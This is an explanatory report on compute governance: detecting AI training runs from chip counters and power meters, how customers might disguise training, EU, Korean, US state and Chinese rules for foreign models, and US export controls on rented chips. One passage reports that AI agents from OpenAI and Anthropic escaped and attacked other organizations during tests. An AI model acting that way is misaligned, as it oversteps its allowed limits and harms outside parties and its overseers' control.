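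When training is rare, a classifier with a 3% error rate can produce more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and this error rate applies to whole jobs. The classifier would correctly flag about 20 jobs and wrongly flag about 30. The provider could reduce the errors by watching each job for longer, but it would still have to investigate before reporting anyone.

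Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether customers could hide their training. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguise, such as making training resemble other work or mixing the two, and improved the classifier after each round. To simulate a new disguise, they tested the classifier on each disguise after training it only on the others. It was right 95.2% of the time on average, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed by someone who had studied the classifier. It caught between 43% and 87% of the training hidden by the hardest of those.

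Disguised training that used several chips was much easier to catch, at 99.6% or better. That is encouraging for providers, because a large run needs thousands of chips working closely together. But the study used at most eight chips at a time, and nobody has shown that the result holds for a cluster of 4,000. The study also assumed that a cloud customer could not tamper with the operating system or the counters, which is reasonable for a managed service but not for a dedicated machine.

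An outside sensor avoids the problem of false counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and their classifier sorted 97% of them correctly. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the software adjusts the model's weights, a step that never occurs when a model is only answering questions.

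They then tried four disguises, which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having been trained on them. It caught the fourth, which mixed small weight updates with ordinary use of the model, only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%. Since the researchers wrote that rule for the fourth disguise, it may do less well against a new one.

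Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single power meter for a whole building could detect training. Their method looks for the cycle of calculation and communication, which repeats about once a second, and follows it even when its speed drifts. In five-minute samples, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of samples without a large training run. Only one of eight ways to hide a run, extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle, helped much. The strongest form of it prevented detection in up to 73% of samples, but the method still detected 87% of runs disguised this way within a day.

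Hiding in this way would also take more computation. In a small experiment, the strongest form needed 93% more to train a model equally well. If the same were true of the 4,000-chip run, it would take about 116 days instead of 60.

These results come from simulated power readings because the researchers had no measurements from a real data center. They also gave 90% of the AI power to one job, which fits a building with a single reserved cluster better than one with dozens of medium-sized customers. The meter detects a regular cycle, but some work other than training also has one. For example, companies often run a model over a large batch of documents, which can look similar to training.

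### Where training and use run together

Developers increasingly combine training and use, which these studies treat as different activities. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts can take a large share of the computation, and the chips do the same work as when the model answers a user. A developer may also generate the attempts on one group of machines and adjust the weights on another.

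A classifier could label the first group as use and the second as training, and be technically right about both. Some of the disguises in the studies mix weight updates with ordinary use of the model, much as honest customers do when they run reinforcement learning. A provider could therefore mistake a normal customer for an evasive one, or miss that customer's training altogether.

Synthetic data causes a different problem. A developer may have an existing model write millions of worked examples and then train a new model on them. While the existing model writes the examples, no weights change, so a classifier has no training to detect. The developer may not have decided to train on the output yet, because it can use a model to answer users' questions today and decide next month to train on the answers.

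Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it can be brief. Some methods adjust only a small fraction of the weights, which produces a weaker signal in the power readings. The provider also cannot tell how much computation went into the original model, which was often trained on another company's machines.

Legal counts of training compute do not follow the technical line between training and use. Under the preamble to the AI Act, the total includes computation meant to improve the model before release, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning fits that description too. Under California's SB 53, the total includes the original training run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The law doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that generating it doesn't count.

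| Activity | Do weights change on these chips? | Counts under the AI Act? | Counts under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attempts made for reinforcement learning | Not necessarily | Yes, on the preamble's wording | Probably |
| Writing synthetic training data | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Answering users after release | No | No | No |

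Whether the compute used to generate training data is counted can decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. Suppose the customer with 4,000 chips first spends 22 days generating training examples, which takes about 3 × 10^24 operations at 40% of peak. It then trains for 60 days and uses another 8.2 × 10^24. Under the EU rules, the total is about 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. A provider with a perfect classifier for training would count only the 60 days and put the customer below the threshold.

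The provider can estimate the total computation, but only the developer knows which parts of it contributed to which model. Better sensors can't solve this, because how much computation counts toward a model depends on what the developer intended to do with the results.

### Checking what the customer declares

The developer therefore has to say what it did, and the provider's records are most useful for checking that statement. Heim and colleagues sketch how a provider might do this. It would first list the kinds of cluster it offers that could train a frontier model, which may be a short list, and then run known jobs on them to record the signals each produces. When a customer rented one of these clusters, the provider would verify the customer's identity, ask what it planned to run, automatically compare the answer with the signals, and investigate unclear cases. This is easier than classifying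 an unknown job, because the provider only has to decide whether the signals fit one stated explanation.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a similar idea on one H200. He recorded the chip's current while it was idle and while it ran a small language model to answer requests, then fitted a monitor to these recordings of permitted work. The monitor raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of training or of disguises. Kimpson inserted 192 short periods of training into the permitted work and excluded four that the recording had cut short. The monitor caught the other 188, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

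A rate estimated from one false alarm is very uncertain. But if every chip in the 4,000-chip cluster had its own monitor and that rate held, the provider would get nearly 11,000 false alarms a day and would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on them.

The monitor also depends on accurate reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the reference, the monitor raised alarms almost continuously whenever the chip was idle, so an inspector would quickly notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector makes the recordings, the monitor can come to treat training as normal and later miss it without any warning. The inspector can guard against some of these failures by running known training on the chip and checking that the alarm goes off.

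Hardware could provide stronger evidence. According to Rahman and Tajdari, an outside inspector would need three things before relying on a chip's own counters: readings that the operator can't alter, a secure signature on the data sent to the inspector, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. These safeguards matter less when a cloud provider checks a customer on a machine the provider controls than when a regulator checks the provider itself or a company that trains on its own chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham, in their paper on hidden computation, note that tamper-resistant readings and verified monitoring software of this kind do not yet exist.

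Another possibility is confidential computing, because the hardware that hides a customer's data from the provider can also confirm which program ran. Heim and colleagues think that, with more technical work, developers could eventually use this to prove that they had run a particular safety test or used a particular dataset. Such a proof wouldn't show whether the customer had also run something else on its other chips.

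| Method | What it can establish | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's bills | The most computation the customer could have done there | The provider |
| Customer's declaration | The customer's account of its purpose, number format and total, including work elsewhere | The customer, and its fear of penalties |
| Classifier using chip counters | The probable type of job | The software that reads the counters |
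| Outside power meter | Whether the power use fits the declared work | The meter and the reference recordings |
| Confidential computing | That a particular program ran | The chip maker and the security of its design |

Only the declaration covers work at other providers, but a regulator can easily check it against the bills. Suppose the customer that divided its run declares 8.2 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit format and names both providers. From the two bills, which total 5.76 million chip-hours, the regulator could calculate that the chips averaged 40% of their peak, which is plausible. If the customer had declared 2 × 10^24, the average would be about 10%, and the regulator would want to know what else the chips had been doing. The calculation would not reveal a third provider that the customer had left off the list.

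## How can a law reach a model that was trained abroad?

Checking a developer's declaration against its bills is harder when the bills are in another country. European officials have no ready way to make a cloud company in Malaysia show them its records, but they can set conditions for offering the finished model in Europe.

A law can reach a model trained abroad by applying to it when it enters the market. A toy sold in France must meet European safety standards even if it was made in Vietnam, and inspectors don't need to visit the factory. Other rules apply to conduct or equipment abroad, such as the American export controls that still cover US chips in foreign data centers. The main AI laws that reach foreign developers are mostly market-entry rules. They give a government some power over the developer, which wants customers in that country, but very little over the cloud provider, which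 usually gets paid before the model enters the market.

### From Singapore to the European market

Suppose a company in Singapore trains a language model on 8,000 H100 chips, which it rents for 60 days from a cloud provider in Malaysia. Neither company has an office in the EU. At 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak, the run comes to

8,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25

operations, which is above the 10^25 at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

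Article 2 of the Act, in the copy at ETO AGORA, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where they are established or where the chips are located. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a developer can do this, for example, by publishing the model's weights for download, copying them onto a customer's computers, or putting the model in a chatbot or phone app. The developer can also offer the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. Even a free release counts if it is part of a commercial activity.

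One example extends "placing on the market" beyond its ordinary meaning. A company can place a model on the market by using it internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Singapore company might be covered if it used its model to decide insurance claims from Spain, even if no one else had access to the model.

Before release, the developer must appoint an authorized representative in the EU by written mandate, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative checks that the developer has written its technical documentation and met its other duties. It then keeps a copy of the documentation available to the authorities for ten years, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*. Under the later paragraphs in RGPD.com's copy of *Article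 54*, officials can deal with the representative instead of the developer. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This warning is useful, but the developer chooses and normally pays the representative, which may know only what the developer shows it.

Otherwise, the developer owes what a European developer of the same model would owe, including documentation, a copyright policy and risk assessment. It must also notify the Commission that the run crossed 10^25 floating-point operations. Because developers have to reserve chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a large run's computation before it starts. It also expects them to report the figure to two significant digits and explain their method. The timing of the notification is awkward for a foreign company, because it isn't a "provider" under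 the Act until it releases something in the EU. Notifying early would be safest for a company that planned a European release from the start, while one that decides on a release only after training would presumably notify when it decides.

The Act places no duties on the Malaysian cloud provider. Its list of covered parties, which Better Regulation reproduces, includes developers, businesses that use AI systems, importers, distributors, certain manufacturers and representatives, but no suppliers of computing power. Moving the cluster to Finland would not change this. Keeping the cluster outside Europe mainly removes other ways to obtain the records, such as a European court order or a tax audit.

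### What the AI Office can find out

*Article 91* of the Act lets the European Commission ask a developer or its representative for the required documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. That probably covers the developer's copies of its cloud invoices. But the article doesn't let the Commission question the cloud provider, and nothing in the Act requires the provider to keep its records.

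| Question | Developer or representative | Tests of the model | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computation? | Its estimate and its invoices | A rough guess at best | Chip-hours and dates |
| Where was the training? | Its statement and contracts | Nothing | Location of the machines |
| On what data? | Its summary and files | Occasional traces | Normally nothing |
| How capable is the model? | Its test results | The best evidence | Nothing |

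The Commission has legal power over the first two sources of information but not the third. To see what difference that makes, suppose the Singapore company wants to avoid the systemic-risk duties and claims that its run took only 9 × 10^24 operations. Developers may estimate their computation from the hardware or from the model's design, and the result must be accurate to within 30%, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). By the earlier rule of thumb for a model's design, the honest answer for 200 billion parameters and 13.7 trillion tokens is

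6 × (200 × 10^9) × (13.7 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^25

but if the company claims that it used only 7.5 trillion tokens, the answer falls to 9 × 10^24. An inspector with the weights could count the parameters. The weights contain no count of the tokens.

The cloud provider's bill for 11.5 million chip-hours would cast doubt on that figure, because the chips would have averaged only about 22% of their peak. The company could reply that it used some of those hours for failed experiments, which the guidelines exclude from the total. The AI Office could ask the company for the bill, but if the company doctored it, the office would have no independent copy to check it against.

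People with inside knowledge may supply some of the missing information. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the AI Office's anonymous channel for people professionally connected with a developer, including contractors. A technician at the Malaysian data center might qualify. A company that builds on the model can file a complaint against the model's developer through another channel, but it probably knows little about the chips.

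In November 2026, several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, made a similar point in an open letter. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about the use of computing power (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They are right about the weakness, but it matters less in the EU than it would under the American state laws, because the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact. A developer that hid half its computation could still fall into the upper tier if its model performed as well as the leading ones.

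### The first requests under the new powers

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. If the answers to an information request are unsatisfactory, the Commission can test the model or have independent experts do so. According to the preamble to the Act at Springlex (2024), it can then require the developer to reduce the risks, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

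*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer for breaking the Act, ignoring an information request, giving misleading answers, refusing access for a test or failing to take a required measure. For a company with less than €500 million in annual turnover, the maximum fine is €15 million rather than 3% of turnover. If the Singapore company had a turnover of €200 million, it could be fined up to 7.5% of that. The Commission might not be able to collect from a company with no European assets, and such a company may worry more about an order restricting sales.

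The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), so the Commission is already using this power on developers outside Europe and the United States.

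The August requests were binding under the wording of Article 91, though there is some confusion about this. The article, which covers models, states that the developer or its representative "shall supply the information", and Article 101 allows fines for failing to do so. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a European representative for model developers, notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information". Companies may decline to answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems, according to Mondaq, but Article 91 makes no such distinction.

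OpenAI and Anthropic have received closer attention because their AI agents attacked other organizations during tests in the summer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings against both companies, though possibly not until January. The Commission's spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or restricted a model under these powers.

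It is also unclear whether a market-entry rule covers these cases. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to a model still in testing, because nobody has placed it on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the definition of placing a model on the market, which requires a company to supply the model for distribution or use. An agent that breaks into a European company's servers has affected Europe, but no one has supplied it. The Commission may have a stronger argument if the developer already sells an earlier version of the same model, since its guidelines treat all of a developer's later work on a model as part of one life cycle.

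### Copyright when the copying happened elsewhere

Training involves copying, and the copyright law that applies is normally that of the country where the copying took place. EU law lets companies copy works for data mining, including commercial mining, unless the copyright owner has opted out. But if the Singapore company copied a French newspaper's archive onto machines in Malaysia, Malaysian law would usually apply.

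The AI Act instead tries to set a condition on the product. Under *Recital 106* of its preamble, in the European Commission's text, developers should have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to respect opt-outs, wherever they train their models. Without such a rule, a developer could train in the country with the weakest copyright law and then compete in Europe with developers that had respected opt-outs. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* traces the rule to this concern for a level playing field.

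*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) examines the conflict between this aim and the territorial basis of copyright. The binding article requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law. If that law does not apply to copying in Malaysia, a developer could argue that its policy is complete without mentioning such copying. The recital suggests otherwise, but it only helps to interpret the binding text and cannot create a duty by itself. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports that Quintais thinks the recital causes more confusion than clarity.

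One reasonable way to reconcile the two is to say that the EU can make a policy of respecting opt-outs a condition of selling the model without claiming that the copying in Malaysia was illegal. The AI Office could fine the developer for having no policy, but the newspaper could not use that failure to turn the copying into infringement under French law. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*, the AI Office checks only whether the developer has a policy and a summary, and does not go through the training data work by work.

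*Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the High Court in London decided in November 2025, shows what happens without such a condition. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability of copying millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability is British, but Getty dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it had no evidence that it took place in the United Kingdom. The public description of the model's first version lists 150,000 chip-hours on Amazon's cloud in the eastern United States. A claim can therefore depend on where the rented machines are, and the cloud provider has some of the best evidence of that.

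Getty then relied on a British rule against importing an "article" that the importer knows or has reason to believe is an infringing copy. It argued that the model itself was such a copy. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article could be intangible, like a file of weights, but held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over imitations of its watermarks in some generated images. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". If the appeal succeeded, it would help copyright owners keep a model out of the country, but it would not bring the training under British law.

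### South Korea, two American states and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. That is wider than the EU's test, since it doesn't require anyone to place a model on the market. But only large foreign companies have to appoint a domestic representative. A company counts as large if it has worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), Korean AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. The fine for not appointing a representative is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large company would probably comply to stay on good terms with the government rather than to avoid such a small fine.

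The American state laws cover outside developers in fewer words. California's SB 53 covers any "person" who trains a large enough model and has no clause on territory. California's courts presume that a state law does not govern conduct wholly outside the state, so the duties tied to releasing a model there are more likely to apply to a foreign company than the duties on its internal use of a model. New York ties its disclosure statement to developing, deploying or operating a model in the state. A court in either state would also need jurisdiction over the company, which usually requires that the company deliberately did business there.

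The US Constitution limits how far one state can burden trade with the others, but less strictly than many companies had hoped. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. By the same reasoning, California could probably require a company to publish a safety framework before releasing a model to Californians.

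China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop a model but do not offer it to that public. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese law, Article 20 lets the national internet regulator have other bodies take "technical measures" against it. In practice this means blocking the service, which requires no cooperation from the foreign developer. Blocking depends on a national internet filtering system that few democracies would want to build, and it cannot delete a model that people in China have already downloaded.

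| | What brings in a foreign developer | Local representative | Heavier duties for the Singapore model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Placing the model on the market | Yes, with an open-source exception | Yes, above 10^25 |
| South Korea | Effect on the market or users | Large companies only | No, threshold is 10^26 |
| California | Training a large model; no territorial clause | No | No, threshold is 10^26 |
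| New York | Developing, deploying or operating it there | No | No, threshold is 10^26 |
| China | Serving the mainland public | Not under the 2023 rules | No compute threshold |

None of these laws makes the Malaysian cloud provider keep or hand over records of the training.

### Downloads, remote access and models inside other products

Suppose the Singapore company publishes the weights for anyone to download. It has then placed the model on the EU market, and it still needs a representative because the model is presumed to pose systemic risk. With 2,000 chips instead of 8,000, the run would have taken 4.1 × 10^24 operations. An open-source release would then have freed the company from appointing a representative and from most of the documentation. The exemption thus removes the local contact in a case where the developer may have no other tie to Europe.

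The Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. A model does not qualify if its license allows only research or requires large users to pay, or if people can use it only on the developer's own paid platform. But once Europeans have downloaded the weights, an order to withdraw the model can stop only new downloads from the developer. It can't remove existing copies, and someone who uploads a copy to another site is not making the model available for the first time.

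Some developers try to exclude Europe through their licenses. Tencent's license for some of its Hunyuan models, for example, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU market is not responsible if another company brings the model into that market as part of its own product. The guidelines don't specify whether a license term is enough when people in the EU can still download the model. A developer that also blocked European IP addresses would have a better case.

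Access through an API is easier to control. The weights stay in Malaysia, European customers have accounts, and the developer can close those accounts or block their addresses if the Commission orders it to. The Commission can also test the model through the same interface. However, the developer can change the model behind the interface at any time, so a test in March may reveal little about the model customers use in June. A European reseller can also make the model's origin less clear if it takes requests from customers under its own brand and passes them on to Singapore.

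In the last case, a local company builds on a foreign model. Suppose a Portuguese software maker obtains the model in Singapore and puts it in an accounting program for sale in the EU. The Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market when the program goes on sale, and the Singapore company is normally the provider, even if it has never dealt with a European customer. If the Singapore company has clearly excluded the EU, the Portuguese company becomes the provider instead. It would then have to document a training run it took no part in, using facts that the developer has no duty to give it. A careful company would drop the model or demand the documents before signing, which is probably the effect the Commission wants.

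### Importers, training records and foreign supervisors

A law could place duties on whoever brings a model into the country. The AI Act already defines importer and distributor roles for finished AI systems, and an importer of a high-risk system must check that the paperwork exists before selling it. Freshfields notes that these roles do not apply to general-purpose models. Extending them would work for the Portuguese company, or for a European cloud marketplace that lists foreign models for sale. It would do little about an API that customers reach directly, and where models are downloaded, it might make every university that copies the weights an importer. Importers would also have no way to verify the documents they check.

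Proof of training records would address the missing information more directly. A developer selling a model above a threshold would have to produce a signed statement from its cloud provider giving the number and type of chips, the dates and the location of the data center. The duty would fall on the developer as a condition of sale, so the EU would not have to regulate the Malaysian company. The developer would ask for the statement when it negotiated the rental, and the provider could produce it from its ordinary bills. In the example above, the AI Office would have learned about the 11.5 million chip-hours without depending on the developer's own copy.

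A threshold somewhat below 10^25 operations would be sensible, since developers just over 10^25 are the most likely to understate their computation. A developer with its own chips would need a statement from an outside auditor instead of a cloud provider. A provider could still lie for a good customer, and the EU could do little to punish it except refuse its statements in future.

The more serious objection is about sovereignty. China's Data Security Law forbids organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If that covers a request from the AI Office, a Chinese developer might have to choose between breaking Chinese law and leaving the European market. Other governments could also copy the rule. China could cite an EU demand for a statement about a Malaysian data center as precedent for requiring equally sensitive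 records from Amazon about Anthropic's chips.

Trade law is less of an obstacle than it may seem, though the position is unsettled. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules differ for goods and services, and it is unclear which apply to a file of model weights. Both sets can restrict discrimination against foreign suppliers. In the closest precedent, the United States banned imports of shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body accepted that a country could in principle set such a condition on how foreigners make a product, but it ruled against the United States for applying the ban rigidly and treating countries unequally. It upheld the ban in 2001, after the United States agreed to accept other programs that worked about as well as its own.

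A records rule modeled on that decision would apply equally to developers in Paris and Singapore, and would accept any reliable evidence, whether or not it was on a European form. The rule should require chip-hours and dates but not the training code, because several recent trade agreements forbid governments to require access to source code as a condition of sale, often with exceptions for investigations.

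The EU could instead rely on foreign supervisors. If Singapore or Malaysia inspected large training runs to a similar standard, the AI Office could accept their findings, much as the EU treats some countries' data protection rules as equivalent to its own. The inspectors would be close to the machines, and the developer would answer the same questions only once. But recognition requires a foreign supervisor with real powers over the cloud provider, and even the United States has no general requirement for providers to keep records of customers' training runs. Under WTO rules on services, the EU would also be expected to give other countries a fair chance to qualify, so it could not easily limit the arrangement to a few chosen countries.

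A law that treats developers from every country equally may still lead to a political dispute, because most of the leading developers outside China are American and the law would fall mainly on them. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, as Bloomberg notes, and he could respond with tariffs long before a WTO panel reached a decision.

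## How do US export rules bind data centers in other countries?

The 8,000 H100 chips owned by the Malaysian cloud provider in the earlier example are subject to US export controls, which gives American officials power over the provider that European officials lack. These controls restrict where certain goods may go and what people may do with them afterwards. Since November 19, 2026, they have also restricted how much computing power a data center outside the United States may rent to companies from China and some other countries.

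### Control after the sale

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and any "transfer (in-country)", which is a change in who uses an item, or what it is used for, within one foreign country. If a Singapore dealer sends a server to Malaysia and the buyer resells it to another company there, both the shipment and the resale may need a BIS license.

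Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but the EAR still apply because a "foreign direct product" rule covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology. A chip stays under US control even after it is built into a foreign server, according to a summary in National Law Review (2026). Foreign products with only a small share of American parts are often exempt, but the November rule removes that exemption for anyone who knows the product is going to a restricted data center.

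Robson (2025) writes in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* that the controls apply to controlled GPUs "in perpetuity". Even a company that only houses its tenants' servers may be liable if the chips or their users are restricted. A license requirement gives the US government a legal claim against whoever has the hardware, though it doesn't switch the hardware off.

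### Rented compute from 2009 to mid-2026

For many years, BIS applied these controls to hardware but not to people who used it remotely. In January 2009 it issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). On this view, a customer in Beijing could rent a computer in Singapore without receiving anything subject to US export controls.

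The opinion became much more important in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies that could no longer buy the chips could rent them abroad. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules on sales. From November 17, 2023, a seller needed a license to supply advanced chips "for an entity" that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This meant a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by having its Singapore subsidiary buy the chips, but the rule did not mention renting them.

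BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came a year after Commerce's January 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers. It required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with allowances that depended on the country, and it controlled exports of the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. The control on weights would also have limited chip rentals abroad, since a Chinese customer has little reason to train a model in Malaysia if it can't take the weights home.

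The Diffusion Rule never had much effect. On May 13, 2025, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office. The same day, BIS published new guidance warning that supplying chips to a foreign cloud company might require a license if the company would use them to train models for Chinese parties. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) explains that the warning rested on existing controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training still seemed to be allowed.

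In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it easier to sell some less advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. BIS would review applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. One condition was that customer checks should prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips. So BIS already treated remote access as a risk, but addressed it only through a condition on selling chips to China.

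The same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which has still not become law.

On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 restriction on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had caused confusion about this. But BIS (2026) also said that its guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using chips they already had. A Malaysian company that rented those chips to a Chinese customer could still reasonably believe it was acting lawfully.

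### Section 744.24

The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule and adds section 744.24 to the EAR. Under this section, suppliers need a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data center anywhere outside the United States if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to or for restricted companies. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US measure of a chip's speed, and the aggregate is the sum for all the chips involved.

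A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. A Dublin subsidiary of a Beijing company is restricted even if all its staff and customers are in Europe.

The limit applies across "linked" data centers, which share resources and work as a single whole. An operator therefore can't stay below it by giving a Chinese customer half its chips in Johor and half in Jakarta over a shared network. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not clearly resolve whether to combine the computing power that several restricted companies rent from the same operator. For example, if two unrelated Chinese companies rent 500 H100s each, each has access to about 7.9 million TPP, but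 a cautious operator would count the combined 15.8 million.

The words "to or for" also cover some customers that are not restricted themselves. The rule's preamble gives the example of a customer that trains models for a restricted company, helps train them, or provides models to it. If a French company rents 2,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, the data center is providing computing power for the carmaker.

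The rule is harder to apply if the French company instead trains its own model and sells access to thousands of businesses, including the carmaker's German office. Read literally, the preamble covers that too. It would make sense to count only the chips that process the carmaker's requests, which might be two or three. If all 2,000 counted, one small sale to a Chinese-owned business could create a license requirement for a whole cluster. The narrower reading seems to fit the phrase "access … to or for" better, but an operator would want BIS to confirm it.

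A license requirement can also arise after the chips are installed. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer, even if the chips never move and have the same owner. Suppose a Beijing group buys the Singapore developer in the earlier example halfway through its 60-day training run. The developer's 8,000 chips total about 127 million TPP, more than ten times the limit, so the data center's Malaysian operator would now need a license to keep supplying the developer.

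The rule has no permanent exemption for existing customers. A data center that was already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a license, not just apply for one, within 90 days. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that deadline as February 17, 2027. The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, although WilmerHale thinks BIS probably has the 12 million figure in mind.

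The main exception is for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products, services or content. TikTok's Chinese parent could use the exception for computing power that only chooses each viewer's next video, but not for a system that generates videos. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten points out that the exception appears to conflict with the rule's preamble, which says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a license.

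BIS will decide license applications case by case. It can also tell a particular company that it needs a license for particular goods and destinations, which lets BIS act against a data center it distrusts without amending the rule.

### The license requirement for five countries

A separate part of the November rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The requirement depends on the destination, not on who will use the chips. A supplier would need a license to send H100s to a Malaysian company even if the company would use them only to serve Malaysian hospitals.

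Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the chips and the parties involved. Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Johor without this license, but a local competitor could not. The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so Microsoft would still need a license to provide more than 12 million TPP from Johor to a Chinese company.

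The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates with its own exception, which the other law firms' summaries leave out.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explained the choice of countries in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. He said the four in Southeast Asia have been centers for smuggling chips to China or renting them to Chinese laboratories. He called Brazil "the outlier" and suggested that its weaker rules on disclosing who runs a company might have worried the US government.

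### How much is 12 million TPP?

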